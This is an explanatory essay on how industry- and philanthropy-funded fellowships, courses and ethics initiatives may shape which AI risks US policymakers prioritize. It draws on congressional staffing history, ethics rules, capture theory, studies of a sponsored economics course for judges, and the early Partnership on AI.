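# How Corporate-Sponsored Fellowships and Leadership Programs Shape Which AI Risks Policymakers Prioritize

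## What are these programs, and why do policymakers rely on them?

A US Senate office working on a bill about artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes takes on an adviser with technical training for a year. The adviser works on the bill alongside the senator's staff and under their direction, but an outside organization pays the salary. Bordelon's October 2023 Politico report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows were already taking part in negotiations over how Congress would regulate AI. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

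Since about 2015, technology companies, technology founders' foundations, and governments have paid for posts like these, and for courses and meetings that teach officials about AI. Supporters see these programs as a remedy for a shortage of expertise. Critics suspect that whoever pays for the expertise also influences which dangers officials hear about first. Political scientists call this agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers take up, as distinct from how they vote on them.

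### Programs and funders

A policy fellowship is a temporary post, usually for one or two years, in which an outside body pays or recruits an expert to work in a government office, a legislature or a think tank. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs one for people who know emerging technology. Horizon trains its fellows and then helps them find a placement (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), fellows decide which host organizations to approach, and Horizon helps them prepare for interviews and pays a full-time salary and benefits once the placement begins. The host directs all the work, so if a sponsor like Horizon has influence, it probably comes from choosing and training the fellows.

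A leadership program is a course for serving officials, usually free to them, on a subject such as AI. The officials keep their jobs and government salaries. A convening is a meeting, working group or study trip that an outside body organizes for policymakers. These categories can overlap, since a course that includes a visit to a company's laboratory is arguably both a leadership program and a convening. The word "fellow" is used even more loosely, and some fellows are on the public payroll. Roll Call (2020) reported on a House program for Gold Star families, the relatives of service members who died, which paid its fellows between $41,134 and $54,324 from congressional funds.

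The money comes from four kinds of funder. The first is corporate sponsors, meaning companies, their charitable arms and their trade associations. For example, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) ran a cohort of congressional AI fellows with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, according to a Politico text that belfry.rip reposted. The second is founder philanthropy, meaning giving by people who made their fortunes in technology companies, or by their foundations. The third is other foundations, such as the Asia Foundation and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, which the American Political Science Association (APSA) tells applicants sponsor people in its congressional fellowship. The fourth is government. Federal agencies have sponsored their own employees as fellows in Congress since the 1960s, according to APSA's *Prospective Fellow Resources*.

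Some funders are hard to classify. A company's charitable arm, such as Google.org, counts as corporate because the company supplies its money. A founder's private foundation counts as philanthropy, even when the founder still runs a technology company, as Moskovitz did at the software firm Asana when Bordelon wrote. This division seems right, but a founder's fortune can still depend on how the industry performs.

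Money also passes through intermediaries, in which case the payer's name is a poor guide to who funded the fellowship. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes four fellows whom the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies sent to Congress in 2017 and 2018. Their disclosure forms correctly named the institute as the payer but did not mention that its own sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute.

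POGO also found a Senate fellow who reported $90,868 from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the year she worked on a large energy bill. The Department of Energy owns the laboratory, which would make her government-funded, but the private contractor that operates it, Battelle, was lobbying on every title of that bill.

### Which risks, and which policies

A risk framing describes what could go wrong with AI and implies what government should do about it. Five framings recur in the programs and in Washington generally.

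| Framing | The main danger | The policy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Damage from systems already in use, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and false information | Privacy law, audits for bias, rights to contest automated decisions |
| Catastrophic risks | Mass-casualty misuse, or loss of human control over AI, up to human extinction | Safety testing, incident reporting, a guaranteed ability to shut models down |
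| Adoption | Using AI too slowly or too badly | Training for officials, faster purchasing, fewer obstacles to use |
| Competition | Falling behind a rival country, usually China | Export controls, research money, wariness of new domestic rules |
| Differing state rules | The cost of complying with many separate state laws | Preemption: a federal law that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules |

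One politician can hold several of these framings at once. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make leading AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He then co-sponsored another that would require them to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models. Both bills address catastrophic risk. He has also co-sponsored three export-control bills, which fit the competition framing better (Irwin, 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*). In September 2026, a bipartisan group of House members also raised catastrophic risk in a letter urging their leaders to respond to "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (FedScoop, 2026, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*).

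The other framings also have supporters. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described how Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, worked with two other White House advisers to push preemption of state AI laws. On adoption, Congress could start in its own offices. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that Senate offices may use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the center of the safety debate.

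Policymakers could in principle address all five, but hearing time and staff hours are limited, and some of the policies conflict. Preemption could eliminate state laws against present harms with no federal law to replace them. The competition framing can even support opposing approaches to regulation, since fear of China is used to justify both tight controls on what American companies sell abroad and loose controls on what they build at home.

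### Why offices accept the help

The simplest explanation is that Congress has few experts of its own to consult. Committee staff do much of its expert work, including investigating, drafting bills and briefing members. In *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, Petersen (2023) counted 1,947 House committee staff in 1994, 1,258 in 1995 and 1,170 in 2023.

The fall of about 35% in a single year was deliberate. Republicans under Newt Gingrich had promised in their 1994 campaign to cut committee staff by a third, and they did so when they took over the House, as Lenhart (2026) recounts in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*.

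Petersen's numbers come from House telephone directories, which can miss people or list them after they have left, and reorganizations can move staff from one category to another. In 1995 the directories also showed 297 more people working for the chamber's officers and officials, so some of the drop may be relabeling. I doubt most of it is, because the total matches the promise so closely. Total House staff grew from 8,831 in 1977 to 9,247 in 2023, while committees lost staff. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) shows that Senate staff also shifted from committees to senators' personal offices.

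Personal offices are a weak substitute. The average House member had about 15 staff in 2023, and the roughly eight who worked in Washington had to cover every subject before Congress. Irwin found that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, until Moran advertised for a fellow to join his personal staff in October 2026. Personal offices usually get technical knowledge from the committees, and Moran does not sit on the ones that matter most for AI bills.

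Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist from 2020 to 2023, uses a House antitrust subcommittee's investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook to show what a well-staffed committee can do. Over 16 months, the subcommittee gathered 1,287,997 documents and interviewed more than 240 people. One policy aide who also covers a dozen other topics could not have done this.

Congress also closed its own technology think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment. The idea for the office grew out of a 1963 complaint by Senator Edward Bartlett that committees were taking advice on science programs from "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized". Congress created the office in 1972, and over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other works, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.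 By early 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million, as AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) noted.

Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment called it slow and accused some of its reports of bias, but their main argument was that it duplicated the work of other agencies. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported that a rescue attempt failed in July 1995, when the Senate tabled an amendment by 54 votes to 45. The office closed on September 30, the date Leary's New York Times article, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (1995), had given. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it.

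In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), the journalist Max Moran blames the closure for leaving lawmakers dependent on industry, and notes that six of the largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. He and Lenhart both want Congress to rebuild its in-house expertise. Congress still has some through its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and then opened a science and technology office, with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140.

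The fellowships existed before the cuts. The AAAS directory of fellows that POGO examined goes back to 1973, two decades before Gingrich became Speaker. But the cuts probably made a free expert harder to turn down. POGO, which itself places fellows in Congress, also points out that offices get talented staff they do not have to pay.

### What the law allows

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in federal agencies, but it does not appear to cover fellows on Capitol Hill. Press accounts tend to cite the act for both, including Fortune (2023) and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

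The Act covers temporary assignments to a "federal agency". The statute's text at govinfo and the regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), define that term to include executive agencies, the courts and a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Botanic Garden. House and Senate offices are not listed. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but the two chambers permit fellows under their own ethics rules.

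Under the Act, an agency can borrow someone for up to two years and extend the assignment for up to two more. The person's employer must be a state, local or tribal government, a university, a federally funded research center, or a nonprofit whose main functions include advising governments or doing similar work for them. Ordinary companies do not qualify. The person must have worked for that employer in a career position for at least 90 days, and the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. Federal conflict-of-interest laws apply throughout the assignment.

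The government can therefore end up funding the salary of someone described as "outside-paid". When the White House borrowed Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University to work on AI policy under President Biden, Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

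A company could also get around the rule against corporate lenders by funding a nonprofit that lends staff. An agency that certifies a nonprofit must ask for its articles of incorporation, bylaws, proof of tax status and evidence of what it does, but the regulation does not require a list of donors. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes what appears to be such a route for private philanthropy: Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supported government fellowships through a Federation of American Scientists project that used the 1970 Act among other hiring powers.

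Both chambers of Congress bar private money from subsidizing a member's official work, but they make an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) defines a fellow as someone in an established mid-career education program who continues to receive their usual pay from a sponsoring employer. That definition fits an employee on loan better than someone a nonprofit hires to place in a congressional office.

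The employer here can be a company, which the 1970 Act does not allow. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company's scientist may spend a year with the House Science Committee on her company salary, as long as she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. More generally, House offices should not give fellows any duties that benefit their sponsors, directly or indirectly.

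A free course for serving staff is a gift. According to a House Ethics Committee summary (2025), the gift rules allow some professional-development programs if the sponsor did not offer the place because of the person's House job and customarily offers the same to others. A free AI course only for congressional staff would presumably need some other exception.

Senate Rule 41, as printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires supervisors to report who pays an outside-funded fellow, and how much, when the fellow starts, every quarter, and at the end. The House had no such requirement when POGO and five other groups asked for one in an open letter, *Congress* (2016).

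The Senate also bars fellows from working on issues related to their funder's interests, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*. This rule can be weak in practice. In 2016 the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000 to a fellow who worked on that same energy bill for a Senate committee while the society was lobbying for nuclear provisions that went into it. POGO thought this appeared to break the rules, though it did not accuse the society of placing the fellow to further its lobbying. The society said it kept an "arms-length relationship" with its fellows.

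A funder's interest is harder to define when the funder is a foundation. A nuclear trade body has an obvious stake in a nuclear bill, but a foundation that wants Congress to take human extinction seriously may care a great deal about the contents of an AI bill even if it would earn nothing from it. One critic told the Washington Examiner that Horizon's placements amounted to the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Horizon responds that the program has no policy agenda and does not consider applicants' ideology when selecting them.

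## Can a course or fellowship paid for by an interested party change what officials decide?

Horizon's defense and the critic's accusation are both about intentions, which are hard to prove. Intentions also may not matter much, because a course can change what officials do even if its organizers only wanted to teach. This seems to have happened to American judges. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) found that federal judges voted against regulators more often and gave harsher criminal sentences after a two-week economics course that corporations helped pay for. The evidence on AI policy staff is much weaker and comes mostly from interviews and news reports.

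### From the sponsor's money to a decision

Several things have to happen before a donation can affect a bill, and a sponsor may have a lot of influence over one of them and none over the next.

| Step | What a sponsor could do | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of subject | Pay for teaching about one danger and not another | Officials take up the funded subject after the money arrives, and not before |
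| Selection of participants | Favor people who already share its view | Applicants' earlier opinions predict who gets in |
| Curriculum | Give some readings, speakers and cases more time | Participants' language and opinions change more than those of similar people still waiting for a place |
| Placement | Steer people toward the offices that matter to it | Fellows cluster in those offices more than the offices' own demand explains |
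| Drafting and briefing | Supply the person who writes the memos and bill text | Ideas or wording from the program turn up in the office's documents |
| Lasting contacts | Keep sending invitations, papers and introductions | Former participants go on consulting the same experts years later |
| Hopes of a later job | Hire former participants, or fund groups that do | Participants go easy on likely employers, and many later work for them |

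Most of these signs could have an innocent cause. Many fellows may work for one committee because it handles the AI bills, and hearings may become more frequent after a fellowship starts because a striking new chatbot came out the same month.

The effect of selecting fellows is especially easy to confuse with the effect of teaching them. Suppose ten fellows arrive in Washington already worried that people could lose control of AI, and the sponsor's course leaves them exactly as worried as before. Ten offices now have an adviser with that worry, and some of those offices might otherwise have hired someone who cared more about discriminatory hiring software. A survey of the fellows before and after the course would show no effect, even if the offices' priorities had changed a great deal.

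The answer depends on whether the program changes the participant and whether the participant then changes what the office decides. With judges, the second question mostly doesn't arise, because the person who takes the course also makes the decision.

### Regulatory capture and cultural capture

Critics of these programs often call the result regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term only when industry influence produces a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. This definition excludes cases where a company talks Congress out of a foolish rule, or where Congress passes a foolish rule that no company asked for.

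In the classic version of the theory, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome excessive regulation because it keeps new competitors out. Later writers added the opposite case, in which industry gets rules that are too weak, or none.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, under which capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. A tech founder's foundation that persuades Congress to worry about human extinction could count as a special interest under this definition. Under the stricter one, it would be engaged in capture only if it were acting for the industry, however influential it became. Some of the quarrel over Horizon is probably about which definition to use.

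AI looks like a field where regulatory capture would be easy. *Law Proofing the Future* points to fast innovation, a wide knowledge gap between companies and regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

Proving capture is much harder. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, repeat a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule can match a group's preferences without the group having captured anyone. This applies to fellowships too. If a senator with a fellow from a safety-minded program introduces a bill on AI incident reporting, the fellow may have inspired the bill, or the senator may have already wanted it and taken on the fellow to help write it.

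Cultural capture is the form of regulatory capture that best fits courses and fellowships. The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea to explain how regulators can come to share an industry's view of the world without any bribe, threat or job offer. Wei and colleagues divide it into three parts: group identity (these people are like me), relationship networks (I know these people) and status (I look up to these people). A residential course with distinguished teachers could plausibly create all three within two weeks.

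The theory of cultural capture is hard to test because capture can look just like learning. An official who thinks differently after two weeks of lectures may have absorbed the sponsor's assumptions or corrected a mistake. Data on the official's behavior can show that a change took place, but not which kind it was.

### What people close to AI policy say

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and one was with a group. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think tank and advocacy staff, grantmakers at a foundation, and four people from European or British organizations. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI.

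Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which here includes private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying, came up in 13. Academic capture, meaning influence over researchers who influence policymakers, came up in 10, and information management, such as withholding facts about how a model was built, came up in nine. Status and media capture each came up in seven.

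Some of the comments directly concern the steps in the table. A British think tank expert said companies hold workshops for policymakers that frame the question of "what are the salient harms and risks from AI". Another interviewee said some government roles have no public funding and companies can fund them instead. A former congressional staffer thought extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to pursue "the most extreme" kinds of regulation. This would be a real effect on policy, but whether it is bad depends on the regulation.

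A think tank expert predicted that companies would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Others thought the revolving door between government and industry was not yet a major issue.

These are informed opinions about which channels companies use, and they don't measure how well the channels work. Wei and colleagues found their interviewees partly through referrals and convenience. They contacted nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI, so people at those companies had no chance to respond. They asked only about industry, so the counts don't cover foundations. Wei was himself a policy fellow at RAND, a research organization. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy, although many were uneasy about how much influence companies had.

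Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed, calling the capture of AI regulation an emergency in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They list 27 mechanisms of capture under five headings: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, elusion of law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They don't list policy fellowships separately. The closest mechanisms are funding for research and education, sponsorship of events, the revolving door, and governments adopting the industry's framing.

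The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and the second most common, complaints about red tape, appeared in 15.

The counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own discussion forum, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35, then settled the differences by discussion.

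Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. News stories would also be a poor guide to fellowships, because a fellow who drafts a memo rarely makes the news.

### An economics course for federal judges

The strongest evidence that sponsored teaching can change official decisions comes from outside AI. In 1976 Henry Manne started the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges. He was a founder of the law-and-economics movement, which wanted courts to think about costs, benefits and incentives. The movement's early leaders were mostly skeptical of regulation, especially labor and environmental regulation.

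The institute ran the course once or twice a year until 1998. The first sessions lasted three weeks, and later ones lasted at least two. They were held at a beachside hotel, with all expenses paid and families welcome. The work was serious, and classes sometimes ran from nine in the morning until ten at night. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

Pro-business foundations and corporations supplied a substantial part of the money. The Washington Post counted 105 corporate contributors in 1980, among them Exxon, General Motors and Pfizer, and noted that such companies almost always had a case before a federal judge. Manne recalled writing to eleven major corporations with a pitch that emphasized antitrust law, and receiving $10,000 from each within weeks.

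Comparing judges who took the course with judges who didn't would prove little, because judges who like free markets may be more willing to spend two weeks studying economics. The way Manne filled the places allows a better comparison. He invited every federal judge to apply and admitted them first come, first served, partly to avoid the charge that he was recruiting judges whom donors wanted to reach. From the second class in 1977 until the late 1980s, he had more applicants than places, so the organizers moved late applicants to later sessions. Two judges with the same interest in economics could therefore take the course in different years only because they applied on different dates.

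Ash and colleagues use these differences in timing. They ask how much each judge changed after attending, compared with colleagues on the same court who took the course in another year. The method is called difference-in-differences, and it is easiest to see with numbers. The ones here are invented:

| Invented example: share of votes against regulators | Before 1980 | After 1980 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
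| Judge A, who took the course in 1980 | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| Judge B, same court, still waiting for a place | 48% | 53% | +5 points |

Judge A moved by 12 points after taking the course, but Judge B moved by 5 points without taking one, perhaps because the whole court was becoming more conservative or because weaker cases were reaching it. Subtracting this shared change leaves 7 points as the course's estimated effect.

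With hundreds of judges and many years, the same subtraction becomes a regression. In simplified form:

*outcome = the judge's own usual level + the court's level that year + γ × attended + error*

"Attended" is 0 before the judge takes the course and 1 afterward, and γ is the effect of the course. In the invented example, γ would be 7 points. The first term removes permanent differences between judges, and the second removes anything that affects a whole court in a given year. Courts also assign most cases to judges at random, so a judge should not start getting different kinds of cases after the course.

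The 7-point estimate assumes that Judge A would have drifted by the same 5 points as Judge B without the course. If Judge A was already losing patience with regulators and signed up for that reason, the estimate would be too high. Ash and colleagues found that, among judges who attended, party did not significantly predict the year they went, though older judges tended to go earlier.

The study excludes judges who never attended, because their rulings were already trending differently before others took the course. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results don't show how uninterested judges would have reacted. The exclusion also makes lasting effects hard to measure, since the judges on the waiting list eventually took the course too.

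### How the judges changed

The data cover about 200,000 federal appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences in the trial courts from 1992 on. Ash and colleagues report three main findings.

Judges who had attended the course wrote more like economists. The researchers scored how close the language of each opinion was to a short list of law-and-economics terms, such as "externalities" and "transaction costs", using software that learns which words appear in similar contexts. The score rose by about 0.36 standard deviations in the years after the course (a standard deviation measures how much scores normally differ between opinions). Before 1987, when the ideas were newer to most judges, it rose by about 0.47.

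They also voted against labor and environmental agencies 16 to 17 percentage points more often. The effect is large but imprecise. The reported standard error for the main short-run estimate gives a 95% range of roughly 3 to 29 points.

In the trial courts, judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, with a range of roughly 1 to 12 points. The increase was about 8 points for non-drug crimes, but smaller and not statistically significant for drug crimes. This difference is consistent with what the judges were taught, because Milton Friedman, one of the star lecturers, always began with the case for legalizing recreational drugs.

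Ash and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the result on regulators. In three of their four main versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before the course. This early shift disappears under several reasonable adjustments while the main effect survives, but they can't rule out that some judges were already turning conservative and the course only reinforced it. The result also disappears if each case counts equally, instead of each year a judge served. The course probably did change votes, but the direction of the change is more certain than its estimated size of 16 or 17 points.

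They also claim that the course could account for about 10% of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. This claim is weaker because it relies on an estimate of 5 points with a standard error of 7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The abstract of the 2022 working-paper version of *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu) also listed laxer antitrust enforcement and more conservative decisions in economics cases among the findings, but the published article's abstract includes neither. The antitrust analysis in the later manuscript had only about 100 cases from the years around attendance, and its results were mostly too noisy to interpret.

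A sponsor can apparently change how officials think without being able to choose which decisions change. Manne had raised money on antitrust, where the evidence of an effect is weakest. The evidence is better for prison sentences, but the curriculum did not emphasize them, and it is hard to see why Exxon would have cared about them. Ash and colleagues leave open whether the donors got a return on their investment.

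### Balanced speakers, unbalanced emphasis

The course appeared balanced. The lecturers included Paul Samuelson and Orley Ashenfelter as well as Friedman and other free-market economists, and everything they taught was mainstream economics. Henry Butler, a former director, used to tell the judges at the end of the course that if they were doing their jobs right, few of their results should change.

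The teaching was less balanced than the list of speakers suggested. Butler remembered Samuelson usually talking about personal investment, while Ashenfelter lectured on using the weather to predict wine prices. The conservative lecturers taught more of the material relevant to cases. George Priest, who taught there regularly, said that Manne had confined the liberals to safe topics: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous."

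Ash and colleagues think the course's academic quality made it more persuasive, because judges are professional skeptics and would have seen through propaganda. Economists with reputations to protect were more convincing, even to listeners who knew their leanings. Judge Robert Carter, who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he also said the course had led him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

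The lectures may not explain the whole effect. The organizers kept mailing material to the judges and inviting them to more events, and some judges went on to advanced courses. Republican-appointed judges who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, the conservative legal network. The estimated effect combines the influence of the curriculum and the lasting contacts, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

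### Utility regulators and Brazilian mayors

Two other studies make it less likely that the finding about judges was a fluke. In the first, the training went against the regulated industry's interests.

State utility commissions set the return that shareholders of gas and electric companies may earn. Azgad-Tromer and Talley studied more than 800 of these decisions from 2005 to 2016 (*The Utility of Finance*, 2017). The average allowed return was about 10.1%, well above what a standard finance model would justify for such low-risk companies.

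Some commissioners and their staff attended a one-week summer workshop sponsored by a center at the University of Colorado Law School. In 2008 the organizers added a day with six hours of finance lectures. Commissions that received this training later allowed returns about half a percentage point lower, which was closer to the model and worse for the utilities.

Commissions chose whether to attend, so those that did might have cut returns anyway. Azgad-Tromer and Talley partly address this by comparing the trained commissions with others that attended the workshop but never got the finance day. However, the paper is a preliminary draft, and Talley taught the finance day every year, so he has an interest in its success.

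The study counts a commission as trained if any member or staffer took the finance day, so the person trained did not always have a vote. The commission's decisions still changed, which makes the study especially relevant to AI fellows.

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which was holding a convention for mayors. They picked 881 of 1,818 mayors at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

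Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their towns were sending such letters. Among towns whose mayors were not invited, 32% were. Attending the session raised the likelihood by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, being invited raised it by only about 4 points on average.

The mayors' experiment has the cleanest design of the three, but it was also the easiest test, because reminder letters are cheap and simple and hardly anyone campaigns against them. The session may also have worked just by reminding mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem, which would be agenda-setting more than persuasion. However, the mayors did not become more likely to offer financial incentives for paying, another common policy for collecting taxes, which counts against that explanation. A trusted association and well-known universities organized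 the session, and Hjort and colleagues caution that mayors might respond differently to other sources.

### From judges to AI policy staff

The judges' course is most useful for assessing Horizon's claim to have no policy agenda. Even if the claim is true, Horizon's program could still affect what officials decide. The judges' decisions changed even though Manne did not pick who attended, he invited liberal speakers, and the judges had life tenure and little to fear or hope for from the donors. A program for AI staff could have the same kind of effect through its reading list alone.

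The effect might be stronger for AI, at least at first. The course changed judges' language most in the early years, when law and economics was still unfamiliar. Most congressional staff are unfamiliar with AI policy, and few offices have another specialist who can challenge the fellow's views.

But the size of the effect does not carry over to congressional fellows. A judge casts her own vote, while a fellow has to convince a legislative director, then a member, and then usually a committee, and any of them can say no. Members of Congress also answer to voters, unlike federal judges, and that pressure may well outweigh anything a fellow learned in a seminar. In the utility data, fully elected commissions allowed returns more than a percentage point lower than fully appointed ones did, a difference about twice the apparent effect of the finance training.

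Another difference is that Manne's lecturers taught from textbooks that most economists accepted, while AI experts disagree about which dangers are most serious. A staffer who hears one account from a fellow can therefore easily find a professor or lobbyist with another. Sponsors with opposing views now pay for their own programs, and some of the programs' effects may cancel out.

Several steps in the table played little or no part in the judges' course. Manne did not choose participants for their opinions, place them in government jobs, pay their salaries or offer them careers. An AI fellowship can do all of these, and it lasts a year or more, while the judges' course lasted two weeks. If fellowships influence policy mainly through selection and placement, the study of judges could greatly understate their effect, because it could not measure the effects of either.

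A comparable test for AI would need something like Manne's waiting list. Researchers could compare offices that got a fellow with offices that asked for one and didn't get one, if the programs kept and shared those records. Even then, measuring an effect would be hard because there are few AI fellows and most of what they write never leaves the office. Ash and colleagues could draw on almost half of the federal judiciary and a public record of every vote.

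## Which AI risks did industry-backed ethics initiatives promote from 2015 to 2021?

Before technology companies helped pay for AI advisers in Congress, they paid for research and discussion about the ethics of AI. Most of this money went to academics, conferences and one large membership organization, so any influence on officials came indirectly, through the experts they consulted. Wei and colleagues call this route academic capture.

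The initiatives mostly promoted concern about job losses and present harms, especially biased or unexplained AI decisions. Catastrophic risks got much less attention. Critics were more bothered that the initiatives neglected the question of whether companies should sell some AI products at all, such as facial recognition for police.

### The White House workshops

The Obama White House organized the first big events, four public workshops on AI that it announced in May 2016 and co-hosted with universities and nonprofits. The workshops covered law and governance in Seattle, AI for social good in Washington, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and near-term social and economic effects in New York.

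Google Open Research and Microsoft Research supported the New York event, according to the announcement that Silicon Valley Robotics (2016) reposted. NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) named the co-chairs as Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research Group. About 100 experts spent the day in a closed workshop before the public session, according to the AI Now Institute, which Crawford and Whittaker later founded.

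The New York event dealt with inequality, labor, health care and ethics. Crawford told the audience the question was who would benefit from AI systems, "who gets to decide how these systems work", and who would face the risks. A company that wanted only to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to support this agenda. The organizers looked only five to ten years ahead, which left out more distant dangers.

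The series did cover those dangers, at its Pittsburgh workshop. The White House also asked for written comments and received 161, from individuals, academics, nonprofits and companies (Felten and Lyons, 2016). The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) published the final report in October and promised a second one on automation and jobs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems smarter than people, called the October report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) because it recommended research on longer-term AI capabilities and how to manage them.

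Officials had therefore heard about a fairly wide range of risks before the companies' own organization, the Partnership on AI, began its work. Terah Lyons, the White House adviser who co-wrote the post about the public comments, soon became its executive director.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind announced the Partnership on AI on September 28, 2016. In the founding press release, preserved in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the companies said they would each contribute money and research. They also promised a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members, and said the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies".

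*Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) described the Partnership as a forum for open discussion of AI's benefits and challenges. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and became the Partnership's founding co-chair. Amazon's representative was more direct about the commercial appeal, telling the press that the Partnership would "improve customer trust and benefit society" (Fortune, 2016).

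Apple joined the Partnership on AI early in 2017. Nearly two dozen more members followed in May, including Intel, eBay and several nonprofits, according to Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*. One of the nonprofits, the research institute Data & Society, said that AI was surrounded by "utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety" and that grounded research could add clarity (Data & Society, 2017). By October 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups.

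Most of Partnership on AI's early money came from multi-year grants by its six founding companies. Its *Transparency and Governance* describes two protections against their influence. Companies' main contributions go to general costs, so a company cannot fund one project and withhold money from another, and directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. These rules limit direct orders but do less about the caution of an organization that needs its members to keep contributing every year. Philanthropy later supplied a much larger share of the budget, but companies still provided 53% of revenue, according to *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

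The Partnership organized its work around "thematic pillars", in effect a list of the risks and opportunities it wanted people to consider. Partnership on AI's *About Us* mentions hidden biases in data, decisions that nobody can explain, lost jobs, manipulation, and effects on privacy, democracy and criminal justice. Lyons told a House committee in April 2018 that the first working groups dealt with labor, with fairness and transparency, and with "safety-critical" uses of AI. The labor and safety groups each had two co-chairs, one from a company and one from a nonprofit (Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters*).

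The Partnership used "safety-critical" mainly for fields like health care and transportation, where a faulty system can kill someone, rather than for catastrophic risk. Its goals included AI "containment", in a long list with privacy and inclusivity, and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, welcomed its creation. But none of the first three groups focused on humans losing control of AI.

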